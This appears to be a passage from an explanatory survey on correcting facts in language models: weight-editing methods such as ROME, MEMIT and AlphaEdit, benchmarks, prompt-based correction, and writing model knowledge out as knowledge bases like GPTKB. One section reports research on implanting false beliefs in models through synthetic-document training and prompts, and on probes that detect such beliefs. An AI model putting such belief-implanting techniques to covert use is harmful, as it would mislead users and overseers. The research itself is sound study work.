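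Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, with thousands of deliberately false facts. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. This was a lenient test, because a third answer could still be more probable than the new one. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model still preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary further training on the new fact also succeeded every time, but the model then preferred the old answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. Meng and colleagues also note that edits work in one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

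MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. It puts the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between wanted and current outputs in a matrix R, and adds to W

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is a scaled version of C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how the two methods differ. ROME requires the new fact to come out exactly right, while MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT moves the banana's output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the plantain's to (0.3, 1.1). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, so that later layers can make up part of what is missing.

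After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J at once, the model gave the new facts correctly 96.7% of the time, or 89.7% when the prompts were rephrased, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. After ROME made 10,000 edits one after another, accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT also damages the model when it makes edits one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made up to 2,000 single edits to GPT-J and found that the model's recall of similar facts steadily deteriorated, although it lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

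AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2024, protects old facts by restricting the change to directions at right angles to their keys. If the engineer in the example protects the plantain, the change can only act along (0.8, −0.6). With a matrix whose rows are (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), banana gives (0, 1), as she wants, and plantain still gives (0.6, 0.8). But the hammer, which nobody protected, now gives (0.75, 0.25). A real network has thousands of dimensions, so it has more room to avoid such side effects, but the protection still covers only the kinds of fact that the developers sampled.

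### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

ROME's developers chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a method similar to the swapping experiments on pronouns. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", then ran it again with random noise added to the subject, so that it no longer answered "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one layer for one word. If "Seattle" came back, those activations carried the information. Restoring them had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last word of the subject, and edits there worked well.

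*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where tracing located a fact hardly helped predict how well an edit would succeed. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the choice of layer to edit alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success. The tracing result for each fact accounted for 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that editing methods normally change, but edits within that range still overrode them.

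Hase and colleagues then designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results had some bearing on success in this version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using them to choose the layer. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the engineer has found where the model stores its knowledge of bananas. Her edit may override the old fact without removing it, and because storage can depend heavily on the format of the question, the old fact could resurface when a customer asks in another way.

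### Editing common sense

These experiments used encyclopaedic facts with one right answer. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the method to everyday knowledge. Questions about everyday knowledge can have several right answers, so the researchers instead had GPT-2 models classify short statements as plausible ("Soil absorbs oil") or implausible ("Tree kicks ball").

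GPT-2 XL started at chance on one of their two datasets, PEP3k, with an accuracy of 51.3%, and causal tracing found no pattern. After training on the task it reached 77.1%, and clear traces appeared in the early layers. Gupta's team then adapted MEMIT to correct the remaining errors. They let the edit act at the subject, the verb or the object, since a judgment about a tree kicking a ball depends on all three. The verb worked best on PEP3k. These are the results for errors that GPT-2 XL shared with a smaller GPT-2 model:

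| PEP3k, GPT-2 XL | Errors fixed | Judgments that should stay the same | Paraphrases right | Supporting reasons right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0% | 100% | 33.6% | 31.1% |
| Edit at the verb | 87.9% | 58.2% | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More training, stopped early | 39.6% | 77.1% | 39.9% | 55.7% |
| More training, fixed length | 99.6% | 25.9% | 68.7% | 62.3% |

The edit corrected most of the statements it targeted but hardly changed the model's judgments of their paraphrases. It also changed about 42% of the judgments it should have left alone. The last column shows accuracy on statements that explain the right answer, such as that trees have no legs and that kicking a ball takes legs. This accuracy did not change, so the model could now reject the claim that a tree can kick a ball while still rejecting the reasons why it can't.

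The higher scores for further training in that column need some caution because all the supporting reasons are true, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also score higher. Gupta and colleagues considered their results promising because editing did less damage than the fixed-length training and fixed more than the training that stopped early. That is fair as a comparison of methods, but none of the three rows would be acceptable to the engineer, who wants one correction to hold however customers ask about it.

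*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) suggests why common sense is harder to edit. It traced everyday knowledge expressed in whole sentences, such as what people want after they get married, and found it spread over many layers, in the attention heads as well as the components that ROME edits. Gupta's team had found commonsense knowledge concentrated in early layers, but only after training the model to judge statements true or false, so they may have located where the model makes that judgment rather than where it stores the knowledge.

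*CONKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries to extend each correction to related claims. A second model, VERA, scores a language model's everyday claims for plausibility. GPT-4o then writes more general and more specific versions of each claim that needs correcting, and an editing method inserts them all. For the banana, this might mean editing "ripe fruit of the banana family is yellow" and "the banana in the lunchbox is yellow" together. Edits that included these extra versions produced more plausible claims than edits without them. VERA was used both to find the errors and to grade the corrections, which favours the method, but two human experts found similar gains in a sample of 200. Zhang and colleagues warn that edits can cause changes in related concepts that are hard to detect, and that common sense has no stable list of right answers to check against.

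A year later, Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, got much better scores with a small, newer model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Their edits gave household objects unusual uses, such as a butter knife that is used in a particular home to tighten screws. After 50 edits in a row with AlphaEdit, the model scored 0.93 on the edited facts, 0.91 on related questions, such as what can be used to tighten a screw, and 0.90 on questions that required a further step.

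All the questions were multiple choice, which is the easier kind of test. The score for leaving other objects alone was 0.87, but it is unclear what this means, because the unedited model scored 0 on the same measure even though no edit had been made that could affect other objects. The model's confidence in a new fact also declined as Reddy and Kuo added up to 200 unrelated edits. A household's odd use for a knife adds a fact to the model and needn't replace one, whereas the engineer's correction has to replace "blue".

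### Ripple effects and realistic tests

In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test what else changes when an editing method replaces a fact, and found that these methods often failed to make the changes that should follow. Another benchmark, MQuAKE, contains questions that require chaining several facts. If an edit installs a new British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is.

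In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to generate such questions automatically. Their program searches a knowledge base for regularities, such as married people usually sharing a nationality, and a language model turns these into questions. After further training on the edited facts, GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 on those facts and 0.5 on the related questions. GPT-2 Medium, edited with ROME, scored 16.4 on the edited facts and 8.7 on the related questions. A third method, which changes individual neurons, did better on the related questions than on the edited facts.

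These figures are weak evidence about ripple effects because the edits had mostly failed, leaving little to spread, and the models date from 2019. Some of the sample questions, such as one about Carl Sagan's occupation, don't seem to depend on an edit. The marriage rule also shows how hard it is to say what should follow from an edit, since an actress who turns out to be Australian may or may not have an Australian husband.

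The results also depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared MEMIT with LoRA, a form of further training that needs less computation, and with putting the corrected facts in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for GPT-J when 16 facts are edited at a time. CounterFact is the set of false facts that Meng and Bau's team built for ROME.

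| Method | CounterFact, choosing between two answers | CounterFact, free text | RippleEdits, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.4% | 20.0% | 54.3% |
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Facts in the prompt | 79.4% | 51.1% | 47.8% |

MEMIT scores highest when the model only has to prefer the new answer to the old one, but prompting does better when the model has to write the answer. On RippleEdits, the model without any correction scored highest. Part of that benchmark checks whether old knowledge survives, and an unedited model has lost none. The free-text scores are also somewhat unreliable, because a program only searches the text for the expected words. One model, asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, passed because it later gave Rome as his birthplace.

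*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Wanli Yang and colleagues, found a larger flaw in earlier tests. Many of them fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked only whether it predicted the next token. This reveals how the answer begins and where it ends. Editing methods had a reported average success rate of 96.8% in these tests, but only 38.5% when the edited models had to answer questions on their own, as they would in actual use. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed almost completely.

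### What a good correction would change

The question that AGM left open underlies the disputes about scoring. Hase and Hofweber's team argue that model editing is belief revision and has inherited its problems, of which they list twelve. One is that a new fact may be compatible with several states of the world. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian, and no one can say how probable each should be. Likewise, "bananas are not blue" allows every other colour, so the engineer should state the right colour and when it applies.

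Edits also lack context. A person who reads that bananas are blue can ask who said so, and whether they meant a variety, a cartoon or a photograph under bad lighting. An editor gives the model only a prompt and a required answer. If a language model is better described as imitating many authors than as having one set of opinions, it is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. A correction might then apply when the model writes like a botanist but not when it writes like a child.

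Hase and colleagues made up a world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated sentences in which some facts make others more likely, for example that people who studied at an architecture school are often architects, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They then edited the model and compared its probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner who applies the laws of probability to the same data.

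In an invented example, 60% of yellow fruits in the training text are sour, compared with 10% of blue ones. An editor changes the model's colour for one fruit from blue to yellow. With no other information about that fruit, the probability that it is sour should rise from 0.10 to 0.60. If it stays at 0.10, the edit has changed only the answer about colour. In the real experiment, the edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal ones.

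The same paper points out that nearly all tests of editing turn true answers into false ones, although the purpose of editing is to fix errors. Hase and others had earlier found that installing a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. A method that can make a model wrongly say that bananas are blue may therefore be less effective at correcting a model's errors.

### Correcting by prompt or by further training

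The simplest way to correct a language model is to start every conversation with a sentence such as "Ripe bananas are yellow, not blue." An engineer can read, date and delete that sentence, which she can't do with a change to a weight matrix. However, the model may not act on it consistently.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a new fact: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and further training on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the fact were true. They used 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly with Llama 3.3. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model treated this claim like its existing knowledge, they checked whether it would set 450°F when asked to write code for a smart oven, budget for more oven repairs in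 a bakery, and maintain the claim when another model argued against it over four turns.

AlphaEdit did badly on nearly all of these tests, often installing one aspect of the fact without the rest. The prompt worked well for the oven code and the repair budget, but the model frequently gave up the claim under pressure. After training on documents, the model passed both kinds of test for most facts, and reasoning for longer didn't undo the change.

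The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes worked for most of the falsehoods and failed only on the more plausible ones, such as invented news.

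Like the inverse cube law, "bananas are blue" would still conflict with the rest of the model's knowledge if someone had installed it by further training, so a small correction might be enough to remove it. This is an inference, because the experiments all installed errors rather than correcting them. If the model had instead learned an error from its original training text, such as that bananas grow on trees, many sentences would support it and it might be much harder to remove.

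Training a separate model on thousands of documents for every correction takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect from a prompt. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on documents about many different false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place at the start of each. Then they put new facts in that place and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. The rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When users pushed back, the retrained model still abandoned its facts more readily than models trained on one fact each.

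The original model scored 9% even though it often went along with the fact, because it nearly always said that the prompt was its source. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure because they want to test how models behave when they mistake a false situation for a real one. For the grocer it would be an advantage, because an assistant that answers "According to the shop's notes, ripe bananas are yellow" tells the customer where the statement came from, and the engineer can check the notes.

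They also found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics did not change. They tested this by asking each model whether various things were real or fictional, including an "Ondari River" that they had made up. The model trained to take facts from the prompt kept most of its ability to tell real from invented.

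A prompt also has room for only so many corrections, so a shop with thousands of them needs a program to pick the relevant ones for each question. Pohl and colleagues tried this with a program that retrieved the four closest facts. On MQuAKE, GPT-J then wrote the right answer 21.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% when all 16 corrections were in the prompt and 15.3% with MEMIT. If the retrieval program fails to connect a question about "the long fruit by the tills" with the note on bananas, the model will answer from its parameters, which still contain the error that bananas are blue.

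## Writing a model's knowledge out as a knowledge base

The engineer could look for mistakes that no customer has complained about yet by having the language model write down its knowledge. A program would prompt it for statements about one subject after another and store the answers as triples, which she could search and count as she does in ConceptNet. The result would be an explicit knowledge base, but it might not accurately record the assistant's knowledge.

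### Triples written by people and by models

The first attempts to write a model's knowledge out as a knowledge base were made because people are slow at writing common sense down, and researchers hoped that language models could do it faster. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) presented a knowledge base of 1.33 million triples about everyday objects and events, mostly from crowd workers. Its HinderedBy relation records what can get in the way of a plan, such as a cat allergy for someone who wants to adopt a cat, so the notation can express at least some exceptions.

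Hwang and colleagues doubted that people could write down enough commonsense knowledge, so they also trained language models to extend the knowledge base. In this method, called COMET, the model takes a subject and a relation, such as (bread, MadeUpOf, ...), and learns to supply the object, such as "wheat". It can then complete triples about subjects that the knowledge base lacks. Three crowd workers rated each triple in a sample, and a triple was accepted if most of them thought it at least sometimes true or likely.

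| What people rated | Accepted |
|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% |
| ConceptNet, commonsense part | 88.6% |
| TransOMCS, which a program extracted from web text | 41.7% |
| Completions by COMET, built on BART | 84.5% |
| Completions by GPT-3, given examples | 73.0% |
| Completions by COMET, built on GPT-2 XL | 72.5% |
| Completions by GPT-2 XL without this training | 36.6% |

The best version of COMET beat GPT-3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. The last two rows matter more for the engineer, because they show that the same network did twice as well after COMET training, although no test subject appeared as a subject in the training triples. The network must have learned most of what it produced about them from ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues suggest that COMET training may teach a model more about how to express the knowledge it already contains than about the world. In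 that case, a list of the model's answers before COMET training would have been a poor record of its knowledge.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to write an entire knowledge base. They showed it ten sample events at a time, such as "X looks at flowers", and had it continue the list until they had 165,000 events. GPT-3 then wrote ten completions for each event and each of seven relations. Removing duplicates left 6.5 million triples, at a total cost of about $6,000. People accepted 78.5% of a sample of these triples, compared with 86.8% for the part of ATOMIC 2020 that uses the same relations.

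To remove bad triples, West and colleagues had people judge 10,000 triples and trained a classifier to predict their judgments. They discarded every triple that scored below a cutoff. The strictest cutoff left 2.5 million triples, of which people accepted 96.4%. The errors removed by the filter included triples whose result contradicts the cause, such as one in which a man can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt.

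These figures also show what the filter cost:

Acceptable triples before: 6.5 million × 0.785 ≈ 5.1 million

Acceptable triples after: 2.5 million × 0.964 ≈ 2.4 million

The filter therefore discarded about 2.7 million acceptable triples along with more than a million bad ones. That loss may be acceptable if the goal is a clean store of common sense. But the filtered knowledge base is no use to an engineer looking for the model's mistakes, because the filter removes them.

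### The GPTKB procedure

West and colleagues chose their seven relations in advance. GPTKB, a project centred on TU Dresden, lets the model choose the relations and, after the first subject, the subjects too. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried it on GPT-4o mini and collected 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. The newest version, GPTKB 2.0, appeared in August 2026 and uses GPT-5.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini for some steps. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, describe how it works:

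1. The program names one subject, beginning with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for triples about it.
2. The model sorts the objects of these triples into named entities, such as MIT, and plain values, such as dates.
3. For each named entity, the program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. It shows the model their descriptions, together with the triple in which the new name occurred. The model picks a match, decides that the entity is new, or answers that it is unsure.
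4. If the entity is new, the model writes a short description of it. The program then searches again among entries with exactly the same name. This matters for names like "Faculty of Law", which 309 entries share.
5. If there is still no match, the entity gets its own entry and becomes a subject in step 1.

The descriptions distinguish the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. When the program identified entities by name alone, the Eurozone had 365 members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. The actual number is 21, and the list is too long partly because it sometimes counts a country and its government as separate members.

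The run took 70 days, cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. It also produced 207,633 relations, compared with ConceptNet's 36. Some of them fit a fact about three things into a triple by putting one of the things in the relation's name, as in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75 km). Someone looking up distances has to discover that such a relation exists.

People checked 200 randomly chosen triples against web pages and judged 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest in between. If 2% of the whole store is false, that makes about 770,000 false triples. But 2% of 200 is only four triples, so the estimate is rough. A standard formula gives the 95% range for a share p in a sample of n:

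(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the range is 0.8% to 5.0%, or roughly 0.3 to 1.9 million false triples. A program that checked another 1,000 triples against search results labeled only 0.5% false, though it labeled more of them "plausible".

That program had seen a description of each triple's subject. In a companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), the same check without the descriptions found only 80% of the triples true and 7.7% false. A triple about "Munich" can look wrong to a reader who is thinking of a different Munich, so people need the descriptions to read the knowledge base correctly.

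GPTKB's content is encyclopaedic, so it would not have helped with bananas. The program queries the model only about named entities. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, print a prompt adapted from the first version, with an instruction to return an empty list for any other subject. Bananas could still appear as the product of some fruit company, but the program wouldn't go on to query their colour. The restriction is there because, in early trials without a good filter, the program drifted into translations and facts about words. Anyone who used the method for common sense would need another way to keep it on the subject.

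### What the file shows about the model

Even for companies and capitals, the file depends on the procedure as well as the model. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined GPTKB version 1.5, which contains 100 million triples from GPT-4.1, and put its accuracy at 75%. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same share of true triples from automatic and manual checks, but the automatic check classified 19.5% as false, compared with 14% for the manual check.

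Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and conclude that such tests overstate what the model knows. The comparison is loose because multiple choice is easier and MMLU covers different facts. Version 2.0's higher accuracy is also hard to interpret because both the model and the procedure had changed.

Some errors in the file probably don't come from the model. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples they could not verify. In 32 the object was wrong, and in nine the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the program had merged relations it should have kept apart. Elsewhere it had merged "founder" with "founder of", so a company could appear to have founded a person.

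The file also records many symmetric facts in only one direction. For example, only 16% of the marriages in version 1.5 appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of the one-sided marriages and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse fact. It gave the right name nine times, a wrong name 78 times and no name 13 times. They infer that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but they had asked it to produce a name, and it might have done better on a yes-or-no question about the same couple. The result does show that a triple in the file is weak evidence that the model can use the fact in reverse. In Cyc, a single rule that marriage is symmetric would supply all the missing facts.

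A written knowledge base is most useful for counting. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, it answered that it knew of more men. But in version 1.5 of the knowledge base, women outnumber men by 1.16 to 1 among subjects whose gender is stated, which asking the model didn't reveal. Only about 22% of the entries for people state a gender, however, so the count may reflect when the model tends to mention gender. In version 2.0, men outnumber women by about 70,000 to 34,000. The newer model may contain information about more men, or the new procedure may have led to different people, and we can't tell which from the files.

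Giordano and Razniewski tested how much the result changes from one run to the next. To keep the runs short, they limited them to narrow topics such as ancient Babylon, and ran the same model ten times on each with identical settings. They compared the entities in each pair of runs:

overlap = entities in both runs / entities in either run

If one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk and Babylon, and another finds Hammurabi and Ishtar, they share one of four distinct entities, so the overlap is 1/4. The average overlap between the Babylon runs was 0.33. When near-identical names also counted as matches, 58% of the entities in one run had a match in another. Each run found about 1,700 entities, and the runs agreed more on famous entities than on obscure ones.

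| What changed between runs | Entities with a close match |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3% |
| The first subject | 57.9% |
| More randomness in the model's answers | 57.2% |
| The model | 49.7% |
| The language of the prompts | 21.8% |

Changing the starting point made hardly any difference, so the choice of Vannevar Bush probably didn't matter much for GPTKB. Changing the language had a large effect. The Turkish run found 412 entities, while the Italian run had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after four days. The Italian run had been producing longer and longer names for things it already had, such as the government of Elam. Translating everything into English first raised the figure for languages only to 28.1%. Some models had the same trouble stopping. Teuken, for example, kept adding "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king and counted each version as a new entity.

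Everyday customs differ from place to place, which also raises the question of which language a model should write its common sense in. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o wrote if-then statements about local habits, such as breakfast in Indonesia. English often gave more coherent results than the culture's own language, though the researchers had expected the opposite. An engineer whose customers speak Indonesian might therefore get a more coherent knowledge base in English, but it would be a poor guide to what the assistant tells those customers in Indonesian.

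A missing entry is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. In the Babylon experiment, the model wrote seven triples about the Celestial Bull in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight. The program often never reached an entity because the model had left out the triple that led to it. Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several runs. When they kept only the entities that three runs had in common and compared this list with those from other groups of three, the share of close matches rose to 75%. The combined list is more stable but shorter, and it is likely to leave out mistakes that the model makes only occasionally.

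If the engineer finds (green banana, HasProperty, spoiled) in such a file and deletes it, the assistant will still tell customers to throw green bananas away, because it doesn't consult the file. Hu and colleagues call GPTKB 2.0 a "materialized approximation" of the model's beliefs. Their website shows which candidates the model considered when it merged two names, but it gives no evidence that a triple is true. The engineer can use the file to find likely errors, but she must confirm and correct them in the assistant itself.

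### Systems that answer from the store

A correction to the file would count if the system took its answers from it. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) is an early system of this kind. As an earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), explains, the language model itself stays unchanged. The system stores its answers as beliefs, and a second program, called a constraint solver, reverses those that clash with the others. It looks for the set of beliefs with the lowest cost:

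cost = weights of the beliefs it reverses + weights of the rules it breaks

Suppose the assistant's answers include "green bananas are unripe", with a weight of 0.9, and "green bananas have spoiled", with a weight of 0.6. Under a rule with a weight of 1, unripe fruit hasn't spoiled (these numbers are invented). Keeping both beliefs breaks the rule, for a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.9 for reversing "unripe" and 0.6 for reversing "spoiled", so the solver reverses "spoiled" and the advice improves. If the two weights were swapped, the solver would reverse the true belief. Making the beliefs consistent therefore helps only if the model usually assigns higher confidence to true beliefs than to false ones. People also have to supply the rules.

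The system can also query the model again with related beliefs in the prompt. A successor called TeachMe, which Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2022, does the same with users' corrections. It shows a user the statements behind an answer, stores any correction, and retrieves it for similar questions later. In a trial with real users, its performance on new questions improved by more than 15%. But the language model still writes the answer and may not use the statements added to its prompt, just as the networks in Raman and colleagues' experiments made little use of their triples.

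In 2024 Armin Toroghi and colleagues gave the reasoning to an inference engine instead. Such an engine normally can't match statements that are worded differently, so it can't apply a rule about "unripe fruit" to a "green banana" unless somebody has entered the connection. In their system, LLM-TRes, a language model estimates how likely it is that one phrase implies the other, and the engine uses the best connections as extra axioms. These axioms appear in the derivation, so the engineer can see that the engine relied on a flawed one, such as "green food is mouldy", and add a corrected axiom. Toroghi and colleagues proved that the engine gives repaired axioms precedence over flawed ones. That guarantee is stronger than any a prompt offers, but it doesn't cover the connections that nobody has repaired, which still come from the language model.

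Developers can also train a model from the start to rely on an external database for facts. Linxi Zhao, Sofian Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University did this in 2025 with models they call limited memory language models. They marked facts in the training text as database lookups. The model learned to write the queries but was not trained to predict the answers, so it was less likely to memorise them. When the model is in use, a program fetches each answer from the database, so editing an entry changes what the model writes next.

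Of these systems, this one comes closest to letting the engineer correct a language model as she would correct ConceptNet. But the method suits facts that fit a database, such as a date of birth. The knowledge a model needs to interpret "green bananas" on a shopping list correctly rarely appears in text as a separate fact that a program could mark, so most of it would presumably remain in the parameters.

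### Proposals for larger stores

Some researchers want a new public knowledge base on the scale of Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what it should contain. They propose modules of knowledge that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. Each statement would be written in a notation more expressive than triples and would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Language models could draft much of the knowledge, and people would check the drafts.

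They argue partly from the weaknesses of language models, and some of this argument is out of date. For example, they write that people easily outperform chatbots at basic arithmetic, but models now solve competition mathematics. Their better argument is that people can examine and verify a curated store of knowledge, which matters for uses such as tax calculations even if a model is usually right. They acknowledge that knowledge in one notation is hard to move to another, and that universities are hiring fewer specialists who could teach the subject.

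Checking the triples would also cost far more than generating them. GPTKB 2.0 cost about 0.02 cents per triple to produce. At $15 an hour, the rate that West and colleagues aimed to pay their raters, ten seconds of a reader's time costs about four cents. Spending ten seconds on each of the 38.4 million triples would therefore cost about $1.6 million, over 200 times as much as producing them. A large AI company could easily afford that, but ten seconds isn't enough time to look anything up.

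Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2021 that somebody should buy Cyc and release it, so that researchers could use it to interpret future AI systems. A learned model of the world has a huge number of unlabelled parts, and if researchers could match these to Cyc's huge number of labelled concepts, they could use Cyc's labels for them. But the matching is difficult and may have more than one solution, as with the renamed bananas and limes. An AI system may also have concepts that nobody at Cycorp ever entered. For language models, researchers now have less need of Cyc's labels, because they can use another language model to propose labels for the features.

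Eric Drexler, in a 2021 report called *QNRs*, proposed a knowledge base that is partly neural. Its statements would be linked somewhat like the parts of a sentence, but with vectors in place of words. An entry for "banana" could then include details about ripeness that the word leaves out, and many AI systems could add to the knowledge base and search it. Drexler expected this to be easier to inspect than a model's parameters, because the statements would be separate and the links between them explicit. But a person could not read the vectors without a program to translate them into English. If that program were a language model, it might add "yellow" from its own knowledge of bananas, even if the entry did not include the color.
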